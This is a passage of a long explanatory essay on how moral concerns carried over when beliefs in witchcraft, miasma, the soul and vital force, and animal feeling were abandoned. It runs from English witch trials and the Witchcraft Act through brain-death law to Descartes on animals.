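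English courts did not use torture in these cases, and they left the verdict to lay juries, who were often more credulous than the judge. But here too, people could believe in witches and still object to the trials. John Gaule, a minister who helped to stop the witch-hunter Matthew Hopkins in the 1640s, believed in witches. In 1712 a jury convicted Jane Wenham of dealing with a spirit in the shape of a cat, and the judge made sure she did not hang. One pamphleteer who sided with the judge accepted that witchcraft was possible and attacked only the witnesses.

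The case of Richard Hathaway shows that courts could acquit an accused witch and convict her accuser without deciding whether witches existed. Hathaway was a blacksmith's apprentice who accused Sarah Morduck of bewitching him. According to Hickman's *Smoke, spirits and statute*, he claimed that he could not eat and that he vomited pins and nails. A jury acquitted Morduck in 1701. A surgeon then watched Hathaway and found that he was faking his fasts, and in 1702 Hathaway stood trial before the chief justice, John Holt. The printed report, *The tryal of Richard Hathaway*, gives the charge as being "a cheat and impostor" and trying to take away Morduck's life. The jury convicted him without leaving the courtroom.

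Holt probably did not believe in witches. He had presided over a string of acquittals, and an observer at one of them thought he believed none of it. But the verdict did not depend on his opinion, because the jury only had to find that this accuser was lying. The court was treating a false accusation of witchcraft as an attempt on an innocent woman's life more than thirty years before Parliament repealed the law against witches.

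Educated belief in witchcraft also lasted longer than people tend to assume. In *Witchcraft repealed* (1996), Ian Bostridge criticises the idea that witchcraft disappeared around 1700 with the rise of science, and asks historians to treat prosecution, writing and belief separately. In *Witchcraft and its transformations, c.1650-c.1750* (1997), he finds that witchcraft remained a subject of serious debate well into the eighteenth century, and that politics did as much as reason to make it ridiculous. Michael Hunter dismisses the politics as superficial and credits the mockery of coffee-house wits, whose scepticism respectable clergymen and doctors later adopted.

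Jan Machielsen's review of Hunter's *The Decline of Magic*, in *Reviews in History*, explains why witchcraft would have been hard to disprove. Learned writers held that the devil worked through natural causes that people did not understand, so no observation could show whether he was at work. A few Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, tried to interest it in defending the reality of spirits and failed. Later writers credited the Society with ending the belief in witchcraft anyway. Machielsen thinks educated people dropped the belief largely because it had come to seem vulgar. If that is right, witchcraft is a poor example of science refuting a belief, but still a good example of people abandoning a belief and the concern that went with it.

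### What the remaining believers wanted

Ordinary people went on believing in witches long enough to provide a test of Lewis's claim. Davies reports in *Witchcraft Accusations in Nineteenth- and Twentieth-century Europe* that the devil appears much less often in these later accusations than in the old trial records. Investigators had introduced him into those records through torture and leading questions, whereas most common people cared about the harm. Many villagers seem to have more or less stopped believing in the pact with Satan but gone on believing in witches, without becoming any kinder to the accused. McCormick thought it very unlikely that they could give up the first belief and keep the second.

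A few English people were still asking magistrates to act against witches in the mid-nineteenth century. Others attacked suspected witches themselves. In 1836, near Danzig, eight fishermen and a local magician killed a mother of six by "swimming" her, which meant putting her in the water to see whether she floated, as a witch supposedly would. In 1916 a Somerset farmer named Hill shot dead a neighbour he believed had bewitched his child and his pony. He told the arresting officer, "You don't believe in witchcraft, and the Government don't, but I do." His statement strongly supports Lewis's argument.

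But many of the attackers scratched or pricked the supposed witch as a remedy, not a punishment, because drawing blood was thought to break the spell. In 1876 a French farmer, Jean Baron, ran pins into three people outside a church, declared himself cured, and went happily to jail for fifteen days.

I think Lewis was partly right. People who kept the belief often kept the hostility, and the loss of belief probably does explain why so few people in England now want witches punished. But it does not explain why the executions stopped, because judges largely stopped them while belief was still widespread. The judges did not need a new moral principle to do this, because they began to apply an old rule, that nobody should hang without proof, to a crime that most states had treated as an exception. Lewis's choice between fact and principle leaves out the possibility that people come to follow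 a principle they already have. It also leaves out much of what was wrong with the trials. Courts executed people on worthless evidence, which would have been wrong even if some witches had been real.

### The law, step by step

Hickman traces the English statutes. Parliament first made witchcraft a capital crime in 1542 and repealed that Act five years later. An Act of 1563 distinguished magic that killed or injured someone from magic that did not. In 1604, under James I, invoking an evil spirit became a capital offence whether or not anyone came to harm. The death penalty now applied both to hurting people and to the separate offence of dealing with the devil's side. Lesser magic, such as using charms to find treasure or provoke love, brought a year in prison for a first offence, with six hours in the pillory every quarter.

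Parliament repealed the 1604 Act in its session of 1735, but the printed text, Parliament of Great Britain's *An Act to repeal the statute*, is dated 1736, so historians use both years. The new law kept the old penalty for minor magic almost unchanged but applied it to pretended witchcraft, cutting each session in the pillory from six hours to one. This punishment fell mainly on cunning-folk, the local practitioners who told fortunes, found thieves and sold protection against witches. Davies explains that the authorities had once condemned them for leading people astray with devilish powers, and now condemned them as frauds who took money from the credulous.

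Hickman writes that the Act declared magic unreal and made it potentially criminal to accuse someone of witchcraft. Both statements seem too strong. At the time, the Act's word "pretend" could mean "claim", so a member of Parliament could vote for the Act without deciding whether any witch had ever existed. The Act barred lawsuits against people for accusing others of witchcraft, though anyone who attacked a suspected witch could still be charged with assault or murder.

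The best-known conviction under the Act was that of Helen Duncan, a Scottish medium, in 1944. She had announced at a séance that HMS *Barham* had sunk, which the Admiralty was keeping secret. Prosecutors charged her with pretending to conjure spirits, and she went to prison for nine months. *Which Witchcraft Act?*, a post on a legal history blog, points out that the charge was fraud, though people often call her Britain's last witch. The Court of Appeal held that it made no difference whether the spirits were supposed to be evil or benign, a distinction that had been central to the law in 1604.

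By then the people complaining about the law were religious believers. Hansard's *Fraudulent Mediums Bill* (1950) records the case for the Spiritualists, who had about 50,000 active members in Britain and regarded contact with the dead as the basis of their religion. They objected that the Act caught honest mediums along with impostors. The Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951 replaced it and punished only people who set out to deceive, for money or other reward. T. J. Brooks, a Spiritualist who seconded the bill, conceded that the ordinary law of fraud was probably sufficient, but he wanted a separate offence to show special detestation of people who preyed on the bereaved.

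In 2008, general regulations on unfair trading replaced the 1951 Act and its special offence, and a broader consumer statute has since replaced those regulations. A medium who charges for a sitting is now in much the same position as any other trader who may have misled a customer.

### Where the concerns went

The old crime of witchcraft combined several wrongs, which the law later handled in different ways. The concern about deceit moved from a law about magic to a law about fraudulent mediums, and then to consumer law, where it no longer has anything to do with spirits. The concern about killing needed no new law, because murder and poisoning were already crimes. Anyone who suspected a neighbour of poisoning a child could still go to court. Louis XIV's edict of 1682, which followed a panic over a poisoning plot, both ended witchcraft as a crime in its own right and put controls on the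 sale of poisons.

Concern about pacts with the devil lapsed. Under James I, a person could be hanged for dealing with an evil spirit, even if nobody was hurt. Today, someone who sincerely tries to sell his soul commits no offence in English law, and there is no movement to make it one.

Meanwhile, the word "witch" increasingly referred to a victim. Historians speak of "witch trials in reverse", in which a woman accused of witchcraft prosecuted the people who had attacked or harassed her. Davies reports that 91 per cent of the accused in a sample of English cases were women, and that most of those in a Somerset sample were between fifty and seventy. In 1910 Mary Jane Dance of Worcestershire advertised in a local newspaper that she would take action against anyone who went on calling her a witch. German courts still saw around seventy lawsuits a year over witchcraft accusations in the 1950s.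 Johann Kruse, a former schoolteacher in Germany whose mother had been called a witch by her neighbours, campaigned against the belief for decades.

Some of the blame also moved from the supposed witch to the people who persecuted her, and "witch-hunt" became a term of abuse for what they did.

### Witchcraft beliefs today

People in the English countryside still believed in witches in 1749, when, as The Arts Desk recalls, the clergyman Conyers Middleton declared such belief "utterly extinct". It is still widespread around the world. *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (Gershman, 2022) assembled survey answers from more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories. About 40 per cent believed in some version of witchcraft, according to ScienceAlert, with national figures from 9 per cent in Sweden to 90 per cent in Tunisia. Rates can differ widely between neighbours. Gershman told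 Newsweek that the figure was 80 per cent in Tanzania but 24 per cent in Kenya, and over 60 per cent in Latvia but about 10 per cent in nearby Scandinavia.

Belief in witchcraft is less common among educated and economically secure people, though it occurs in every social group. It is more common in countries with weak institutions, and Gershman notes that this fits the theory that fear of witches keeps order where governments can't. These are correlations, so the weak institutions might equally result from mistrust between neighbours, or both might come from poverty.

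The survey makes Lewis's prediction look too simple. If believing in witches were enough to make people want them dead, we'd expect far more support for killing them in Tunisia or Latvia than anyone has reported. In Lewis's defence, he described witches who had sold themselves to the devil and were killing people, while the survey measured the weaker belief that some people can cast curses or spells that cause bad things to happen.

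Some believers in witchcraft kill people over it. Deccan Chronicle's *52-Year-Old Woman Allegedly Killed Over Witchcraft Suspicion In Bihar* (2026) reported that, according to police in India, neighbours had beaten a woman with sticks in October 2026. allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026) describes a blind man of 87 and his wife of 68 who were killed in November 2025. They had told the police that their grandson was threatening to kill them over witchcraft, and the police ignored them. The wife went back to ask for a protection order, but the couple were killed before she got one. Namibia's ombudsman said that accusers tend to pick on the old and the poor because they can't defend themselves.

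allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that a mob allegedly beat an 80-year-old man to death after a younger relative fell ill and died, reportedly in hospital. The Advocacy for Alleged Witches asked the police to prosecute. There was presumably a medical explanation for the relative's death, but people can accept one and still blame witchcraft. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard found in the 1920s that the Azande of central Africa knew that termites made granaries collapse. They used witchcraft to explain why a granary fell just when certain people were sitting under it.

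Medicine can also explain the supposed witch's behaviour. *Dementia Awareness Challenges in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a survey in Ghana mostly of school students, found that 44.9 per cent believed in witchcraft. When asked how a witch behaves, some of them listed things that people with dementia do, such as swearing at others. Believers were about as common in towns as in the countryside and not noticeably older than non-believers, so the belief may not die out by itself.

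### Miasma before it meant bad air

The Greek word *miasma* meant a stain, especially the stain of bloodshed. A killer carried it and could pass it to others. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, plague strikes Thebes because the man who killed the previous king is living there unpunished, and the oracle tells the citizens to drive him out. Athenian homicide courts sat in the open air so that nobody had to share a roof with the accused. The Athenians also tried objects that had fallen on people and killed them, and threw any found guilty over the border.

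Miasma was at first a moral category much like "witch". It attributed a misfortune to a person and called for expelling or purifying that person. Greek physicians then gave the word a new meaning. *Breaths*, a medical treatise traditionally attributed to Hippocrates, explains epidemics by miasmas in the air that harm the human body, so there was no murderer to drive out. Concern about killing remained a matter for the law.

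### Chadwick's drains and Snow's water

By the time cholera reached Britain in 1831, many doctors believed that rotting plants, corpses and sewage gave off the poison that caused epidemics, and that a bad smell was a sign of it. Edwin Chadwick, a civil servant who had helped design the harsh Poor Law of 1834, based a programme of public works on this theory. His 1842 report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population gave the average age at death of labourers and their families as 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Many of the dead were small children, but the gap was still shocking. Chadwick wanted piped water in every house and narrow glazed drains to carry waste away before it could rot. The Public Health Act of 1848 set up a national board and gave towns the power to do some of this.

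Chadwick's report also argued that filth and bad air made people reckless, intemperate and hard to educate. This largely reversed the view of many respectable people, who thought that the poor lived in filth because they were drunken and improvident, and it moved some of the blame to landlords, water companies and town councils. Doctors such as William Pulteney Alison in Edinburgh thought that hunger, cold and overwork made people vulnerable to fever, and wanted better relief for the poor. In *Public Health and Social Justice in the Age of Chadwick* (1998), the historian Christopher Hamlin sees a drawback in making filth the cause, because it let Chadwick offer drains instead of food and wages and spare the Poor Law from criticism.

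John Snow, a London doctor, thought that cholera spread when people swallowed something from the bodies of earlier patients, usually in water. Snow had an unusually good test of this in the epidemic of 1854, because two companies supplied houses in the same streets in parts of south London. One took its water from the Thames where London's sewage reached it, and the other had moved its intake upstream. The neighbours breathed the same air, so if miasma was the cause, their water company should not have mattered. In the first seven weeks, Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with the dirty water and 37 per 10,000 with the cleaner water.

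In 1855 Snow told a parliamentary committee that the fumes from bone-boiling and similar trades did not cause epidemics. *The Lancet* attacked him for helping the polluters. His opinion was unwelcome partly because sanitary reformers feared that if the smells were harmless, the duty to remove their source would lapse.

The fear was reasonable but mostly mistaken, because much of what the reformers wanted, including good drains and clean water, was also required by Snow's theory. The two theories did sometimes conflict, and acting on the wrong one could then kill people. In the late 1840s, Chadwick and his allies had London's sewers flushed into the Thames to get rid of the stench, although many Londoners drank from the river. After the hot summer of 1858 made the smell unbearable even in Parliament, the government paid for new sewers that carried the waste downstream of the city. The belief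 in miasma was a large part of the reason for building them, but they also protected the water supply.

### Germs and the duty to keep clean

In 1884 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes cholera. Germ theory explained epidemics without poison from rotting matter, but the sanitary duties remained. Nancy Tomes, in *The Gospel of Germs* (1998), describes how Americans adopted the new theory. Early popularisers kept most of the rules about drains, damp and dust, but now justified them by saying that germs lived in those places. Families still feared sewer gas, now as a carrier of germs. The rules became more demanding over time, because a room that looked and smelled clean could still be dangerous.

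Concern about miasma is a fairly clear case of carry-over. People had wanted to avoid disease all along, and cleaning still seemed to help. By contrast, explaining illness by disease instead of witchcraft had left witch-hunters with no useful action to take against a witch.

Around 1900 Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued that cleaning streets and clearing rubbish did little to prevent disease. He said health departments should instead look for infected people and teach everyone to wash their hands. Tidy streets then became largely a matter of comfort and civic pride, while the duty to prevent disease came to concern particular acts such as spitting, coughing and handling food.

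Some of the blame shifted from places to people. Chadwick had blamed a filthy court or an undrained street, but a health officer could now blame the person who carried the germ. The most famous example is Mary Mallon, an Irish immigrant and cook in New York who carried typhoid without being ill. The city confined her for about 26 years in total. Fear of germs reinforced prejudice against immigrants and the poor. But reformers could use the same fear to argue for better housing and working conditions, because germs from a sweatshop could reach a rich customer on the clothes made there.

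### What went out with the bad air

Chapin also thought that diseases rarely spread through the air. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, argue that this overcorrection did lasting damage. Chapin was fighting what remained of miasma theory, and he feared that people who blamed the air would not bother to wash their hands. His view prevailed, and for about fifty years medical authorities treated airborne spread as unimportant for all the major respiratory diseases, until experiments showed in 1962 that tuberculosis spreads that way. Even then they accepted it for only a few diseases. When COVID-19 appeared, health agencies told people to keep their distance and clean surfaces, and in March 2020 the World Health Organization wrongly announced that the disease was not airborne.

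The old sanitary duty to provide fresh air lapsed when it should have continued. Victorian reformers had insisted on fresh air as well as clean water, for reasons that were wrong in detail. After germ theory discredited the "bad air" explanation of disease, a doctor who worried about the air in a classroom could sound outdated.

It is hard to say how much of the delay in 2020 came from this history. Several of the scientists who make the argument had campaigned for recognition of airborne spread, so they had reason to look for an explanation of why others resisted. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (2021) also compares the delay with the slow abandonment of miasma in the fight against cholera, but partly blames a preference for data over theory. Officials wanted randomised trials of masks and gave less weight to evidence about how particles move through a room. The World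 Health Organization broadened its advice on masks in December 2020 and began to stress ventilation in early 2021, about a year after the pandemic began.

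## Souls and vital force: two accounts of what makes a life matter

People believed in witches and miasmas because they wanted to explain harm, and in souls and a vital force because they wanted to explain what a corpse has lost. The vital force was supposed to make a body live, and the soul to make a human being think, choose and, on most accounts, survive death. Scientists stopped using both ideas long ago, but most of the public still believes in the soul.

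According to Pew Research Center's *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (2025), 86 per cent of US adults believe that humans have a soul or spirit as well as a body, slightly more than believe in God or a universal spirit. The figure is still 82 per cent among adults born between 2000 and 2006, according to Christianity Today's report on the same survey of more than 36,000 people.

Most Americans can still say that murder is wrong because people have souls, and they have never had to object to killing without that belief. We can see what happens without it in philosophy, law and medicine, where people learned to argue about responsibility and death without mentioning souls.

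### The moral work of the soul

Christian writers used the soul to answer several moral questions. Everyone had one, so a beggar and a king were equal in the respect that mattered most. The soul that had sinned outlived the body, so it could be judged after death. Human life was sacred in a way that an ox's was not, because God had given humans immortal souls.

If the soul is immortal, a murderer cannot destroy it, so it is not obvious why killing is such a great harm to the victim. John Locke, the English philosopher who did most to move the discussion away from souls, argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that killing people is wrong because they are God's property and nobody else may destroy them. Belief in equal souls also did little to make people treat each other as equals. In 1667 Virginia's assembly conceded that slaves could be baptised but enacted that baptism did not free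 them.

### Locke's person

Plato, Descartes and many others held that a person must have an immaterial soul, and that people stay the same over time because their souls do. Locke separated persons from souls in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he thought we must settle what a word means before we can ask what makes the thing it names the same over time.

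Locke defined a person as a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. He also called "person" a *forensic* term, one that belongs to courts and judgments. We use it to assign actions, and the credit or blame for them, to beings who can understand a law and can be happy or miserable. He thought consciousness makes someone the same person over time, as far back as it reaches to past thoughts and actions.

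Locke tested this on imaginary cases. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with all the prince's thoughts, the result would be the same person as the prince but the same "man", or living human being, as the cobbler. If one body had two consciousnesses, one by day and one by night, that shared no memories, they would be two persons, even if a single soul did the thinking for both. If one consciousness could pass from one soul to another, the two souls would make one person. Locke also repeated a traveller's tale about a parrot that conversed rationally, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* take as a sign that he was open to persons who are not human.

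Locke wrote that if Socrates awake shares no consciousness with Socrates asleep, punishing the waking man for the sleeper's thoughts would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his twin did.

Locke believed in souls and thought it very probable that they are immaterial, but he also thought nobody could know this, because God might have given matter the power to think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Immateriality of the Soul and Personal Identity*, he added that the great ends of religion do not need an immaterial soul. He still expected God to judge the dead. Weinberg (2011), in *Locke on Personal Identity*, reports wide agreement that Locke's theory of personal identity was meant to complement his moral and theological commitments.

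Locke offered a replacement for the concept of the soul while nearly everyone still believed in souls. His account of responsibility did not depend on what souls consist of, so later philosophers could stop believing in souls and still hold wrongdoers responsible.

### Clarke, Butler and Reid

Several of Locke's readers thought he had endangered religion. In early pamphlets, they complained that he had not proved the soul immortal, and that since he denied that people are always thinking, he must suppose that we wake with new souls each morning. Catharine Trotter Cockburn replied in 1702 that a soul that stops thinking for a night need not become a new soul, just as a body that stops moving does not become a new body when it moves again. She added that if God is all-powerful, he can make even a material soul immortal.

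In 1707 and 1708 the clergyman Samuel Clarke argued the matter in print with Anthony Collins, a friend of Locke's. Collins went further than Locke, holding that thinking probably results from how a material system is put together. Clarke objected that the particles of a brain are always changing, so a consciousness passed from one set of particles to the next would only resemble the earlier one, and God would be punishing a copy of the sinner. He added that God could give the same consciousness to several bodies at once, and Collins would have to call them all one person. Parfit's surgeon example raises the same difficulty, but Clarke concluded from it that we need souls.

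Joseph Butler argued in 1736 that Locke's account of personal identity is circular. When I am conscious of having done something, I am conscious that *I* did it. This consciousness presupposes that I am the same person, so it cannot be what makes me the same person. Butler added that people are still the ones who performed their past actions, whether or not they remember them.

Thomas Reid derived a contradiction from this last point in 1785. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the general doesn't remember the flogging, so the theory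 also implies that he and the boy are different people.

Some of Locke's defenders deny that he meant memory by "consciousness". Another reply is that an overlapping chain of memories is enough, as Parfit later held in defining relation R. This reply removes the contradiction, but it is incompatible with the moral claim about Socrates, because it would make people answerable for things they could never remember doing.

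Clarke, Butler and Reid thought that only an immaterial substance can stay strictly the same through time. David Hume agreed that nothing in our experience stays the same in this way, but he did not posit an immaterial substance. When he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, love or pain, and he concluded that the lasting self is a fiction of the imagination. He still wrote at length about pride, virtue and justice in the later parts of the same book, which suggests that moral concern does not depend on a lasting self.

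### Which roles found a successor

People came to attribute responsibility to the person rather than the soul. In a 1769 defence of Locke, Edmund Law argued that a person is the quality that makes a human being answerable to laws, not a thing. A modern criminal court considers what the defendant intended and whether he was sane, without needing to consider his soul. People also came to attribute thinking and feeling to the mind, and later to the brain. Judgment after death remained a religious belief, and those who lost that belief did not replace it.

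Equal worth was harder to transfer from the soul to Locke's idea of a person. Every human being was supposed to have a soul, but not every human being can reason or think about its own past. A newborn baby does not fit Locke's definition of a person, and neither does someone with very advanced dementia. The philosopher Michael Tooley accepted the consequence in 1972 and argued that newborn babies have no right to life. Few people agreed with him. Most have kept the protection that came with the soul but base it on being human, or on a looser idea of a person than Locke's. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), for example, gives everyone equal dignity from birth and mentions neither God nor the soul.

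This is a case of carry-over, although the moral concern split in the process. Locke's concept of a person explains well why we may blame someone, but it doesn't explain well why we must not kill a baby.

### The principle of life

*Vitalists* held that a living thing must contain something more than the right parts in the right arrangement. A fresh corpse still has all its organs, but they thought it lacked this extra thing. Some thought the missing thing was a fine fluid like electricity, and others thought it was a force that made chemicals combine differently in living bodies.

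John Abernethy, a well-known London surgeon, defended the theory of a vital fluid in lectures to the Royal College of Surgeons in 1814, crediting it to the anatomist John Hunter. In *Physiological Lectures and Discourses*, he argued that a subtle, mobile substance in the nerves and muscles would explain how sensations reach the brain so fast, why living flesh does not rot and how animals control their temperature. He thought the substance was electricity or something similar.

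He ended with a moral argument. If philosophers accepted that life is something invisible and active "superadded" to (added on top of) the structure of the body, he said, they would see equal reason to believe that a mind is added to life. He claimed that belief in an independent mind tends to produce "virtuous, honourable, and useful actions". Shortly before this, he had advised his audience that when opinions are uncertain, it is wise to adopt the ones that lead to good conduct. The prospect of good conduct may be a reason to hope that the theory is true, but it is not evidence for the theory.

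### Abernethy against Lawrence

William Lawrence had moved into Abernethy's house as a sixteen-year-old apprentice in 1799. In 1816 he lectured at the College himself and ridiculed his old teacher's theory without naming him. Abernethy defended it again in 1817, and Lawrence replied in a book of lectures in 1819. Aylward (2019), in *Revitalising a nineteenth century debate about life*, points out that Lawrence was a kind of vitalist too. Following the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, he located the powers of life in the body's organised tissues and saw no need for an extra substance.

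Lawrence treated the mind in the same way. In a passage that Plant Morphology quotes, he argued that if human thought requires an immaterial principle added to the brain, so does the thought of the cleverer animals, which differs from ours only in degree. We would then have to grant the principle to simpler and simpler animals, down to the oyster and the sea anemone. Descartes had avoided this conclusion by denying that any animal has a soul. Lawrence took it as a reason to do without the principle. He insisted, though, that he was speaking only as a physiologist and that the religious doctrine of the soul rested on a different kind of truth.

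Few of his critics accepted the distinction. The *Quarterly Review* accused him of turning the College's lecture room into a school of *materialism*, the view that everything about us, including thought, depends on matter. The governors of the asylum where he was surgeon suspended him, and he withdrew the book to make peace with them.

Other publishers then pirated Lawrence's book. In 1822 he asked the Court of Chancery to stop one of them, whose lawyers argued that the law should not protect such a wicked book. They said it taught that death was an eternal sleep, after which nobody would have to answer for his actions. Lawrence's lawyer replied that a materialist can believe that the mind depends on the body and still expect God to raise both from the dead. Cockburn had defended Locke in much the same way. The Lord Chancellor ruled the book blasphemous, as Theories of Race's *William Lawrence*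 recounts, and Lawrence lost his copyright. Anyone could then print the book, and several publishers did. Lawrence's career recovered, and he later became surgeon to Queen Victoria.

Historians have usually seen the quarrel as part of the politics of the time, with Abernethy on the side of church and state and Lawrence on the side of revolutionary France. Aylward thinks this is too neat, partly because electricity also had radical associations. But the arguments in court show that the critics feared people would behave badly if they did not expect punishment after death. The vital force mattered to them because it made the soul easier to believe in.

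Lawrence's own book is a small test of their fear. He denied that science had any use for an immaterial mind, but he condemned slavery and insisted that all human beings belong to one species. He still ranked the races and thought Africans inferior to Europeans in intellect and moral feeling. So he did not lose all concern for people when he gave up the immaterial principle as an explanation. But someone who believes that minds are unequal and no longer appeals to equal souls needs another reason to treat people as equals, and Lawrence's physiology did not supply one.

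### Wöhler's urea

In 1828, the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance in urine, without using an animal. *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (Ramberg, 2000) shows that this did not destroy vitalism. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Vital Force* still repeats the popular story that this one experiment did.

Wöhler combined cyanic acid with ammonia, expecting a salt, but got white crystals that turned out to be urea. He was delighted, and wrote to his teacher Jakob Berzelius that he could make urea without a kidney. But chemists at the time found it most curious that two substances with such different properties, urea and the expected salt, could contain the same elements in the same proportions. Nine years later, Berzelius opened the organic section of his textbook with twenty-six pages on how living and non-living matter differ. He described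 a vital force that lies entirely outside the chemical elements, and did not mention urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound.

Wöhler's synthesis of urea could not have settled whether living things depend on a vital force. The biologist Peter Medawar, replying to a reader in The New York Review of Books in 1970, pointed out that Wöhler's cyanates came from dried blood, hoofs and horns, so a vitalist could say that the force had come from the ingredients. Wöhler himself recognized this objection. Even a synthesis from pure elements would have shown only that one simple waste product can form without a vital force, leaving open whether an organ such as a kidney can.

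The earliest printed version of the legend that Ramberg found is in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry from the 1840s, which says that Wöhler destroyed the distinction between organic and inorganic substances. Later textbooks added the claim that Wöhler had disproved the vital force, and organic chemists came to treat the story as the founding of their subject. But vitalism faded over several generations, as chemists made more and more organic compounds and physiologists explained animals' heat and movement with ordinary physics. The embryologist Hans Driesch was still defending a version of vitalism in the early twentieth century.

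### Whether anyone cared about the force

There is little sign that anyone cared less about living things because science had abandoned the vital force, most likely because their concern had never depended on it. Abernethy's lectures are good evidence of this, since he believed in the force as firmly as anyone. He held that plants are alive in the same sense as animals, and that neither life nor movement implies feeling. He described using electricity to make the muscles of an amputated leg contract for hours. He believed the leg still had the vital force, but thought it absurd to suppose it could suffer. So by his account, something could have the force without giving anyone a reason to be kind to it.

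People who valued life as such valued being alive, and this did not depend on a theory of what life consists of. After physiologists abandoned the idea of a vital force, everything that people had called alive was still alive, and a doctor who felt bound to keep a patient alive still had the same duty. The soul was different because people had used it directly to explain why human beings are equal and why they must answer for what they do.

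The word "alive" covered several things that had always ended at about the same time. When the heart stopped, breathing stopped, the mind was gone, and the body soon began to decay. Nobody had to decide which of these mattered until ventilators could keep the heart and lungs going after the mind was gone.

### Redrawing the line at death

In 1968, a Harvard committee proposed tests for brain death. The patient must be unresponsive, have no reflexes, and not move or breathe without a ventilator, and doctors should repeat the tests after a day. The committee gave practical reasons for calling such patients dead, including the burden on families and hospitals and the need for organs to transplant, but it did not explain why they were dead. Its report called the condition "irreversible coma", although people in comas are normally alive.

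Locke's distinction between a person and a man suggests two possible explanations. One is that the person has gone, because consciousness will never return. This explanation would also make patients in a permanent vegetative state dead, though they breathe without help and sometimes open their eyes. Few people would agree to bury them. The other explanation is that the human organism has died, even though a machine keeps parts of it working.

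The US President's Commission on medical ethics chose the second explanation in its 1981 report, *Defining Death*. It argued that the brain makes the body function as an integrated whole, and that without a brain there is only a collection of organs, which a ventilator can keep going for a short time. This view is closer to Lawrence's than to Abernethy's, since it explains life by organisation, with no further ingredient. It also let people who disagreed about souls and persons support the same law.

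That law was the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model for the states to adopt. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts such models, wrote it in 1980 with the President's Commission and the national associations of doctors and lawyers (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the act, people are dead if either their circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped.

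The claim that a body needs a working brain to function as an integrated whole turned out to be wrong. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the heart kept beating for a week or more after a diagnosis of brain death. One patient, a boy who met the criteria at the age of four, lasted about twenty years. With a ventilator and nursing care, such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections and grow, and some have carried a pregnancy until doctors could deliver the baby. They seem to be integrated organisms even though their brains have stopped working.

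A second problem is that the law requires all functions of the entire brain to have ceased, but doctors test only for coma, breathing and reflexes that depend on the brain stem. Some patients who meet all the tests do not strictly meet the legal standard, because the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, still helps to regulate their hormones. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists this among the questions for a committee that the Uniform Law Commission set up to update the act, along with whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent".

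One proposal was to define death by what doctors test: permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center objected in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that doctors could then declare people in a persistent coma dead. This overstates the change, because coma alone would not have been enough. The Catholic bishops made a better argument when they said, as Angelus News reports, that the proposal would replace the death of the whole brain with the death of part of it. Opposition also came from outside the church. According to BioEdge, 107 experts in medicine, law and philosophy had rejected an earlier proposal by three physicians. But NYU Langone describes a study in which the neurologist Ariane Lewis surveyed 41 organisations and found that most medical organisations wanted the law revised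 to match their practice.

The committee stopped work in 2023. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, it told participants that it would schedule no more drafting meetings for the time being. Its leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), still called the effort paused in *By Statute or by Common Law?*. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a late 2025 commentary on a history of the act, says that the committee abandoned the effort. It attributes this to the discovery that a body can live for years after the diagnosis, which left the commissioners unable to agree on what the law was supposed to describe.

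The old wording therefore stands, although the reason behind it has failed. Doctors still disconnect ventilators and remove organs. But states apply the standard differently, so a person can be dead in one state and alive in another, as BioEdge puts it. In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead after throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people refuse a diagnosis of brain death on religious grounds, and her heart kept beating there until 2018.

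Both sides of this dispute think killing is as serious as ever and want surgeons to take hearts only from the dead, but they disagree about who is dead. Those who think Jahi McMath died in 2013 can no longer rely on the claim that her body had stopped working as a whole. They can say that she died when her mind did, which is roughly Locke's answer, but then they have to explain why a patient who breathes unaided and will never be conscious again is still alive.

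## Animals as machines: concern withdrawn and restored

The belief that every human has an immortal soul helped protect people, but it did little for animals. Before the seventeenth century, most European philosophers thought that animals had a lesser kind of soul that let them feel and move. René Descartes decided that animals have no such soul and are machines. Physiologists have since found far more machinery in animals than he did, yet most scientists who study the question now think that at least mammals and birds have feelings.

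### Descartes's claim

As Hatfield explains in *Animals*, followers of Aristotle held that plants have a soul that makes them grow, animals have one that also lets them feel, and only humans have one that reasons. The capacity to feel gave animals little protection. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas taught that God had made animals for human use and that people were therefore allowed to kill and eat them.

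Descartes did away with the lower souls. In his theory, the world contains matter, which has only size, shape, position and motion, and minds, which think and take up no space. An animal's body works like a hydraulic machine. A noise or an empty stomach changes the flow of a very fine fluid through the nerves to the muscles, and the animal runs away or looks for food. The human body works the same way but is joined to a mind. Descartes counted feeling as a kind of thinking, so nothing without a mind could feel.

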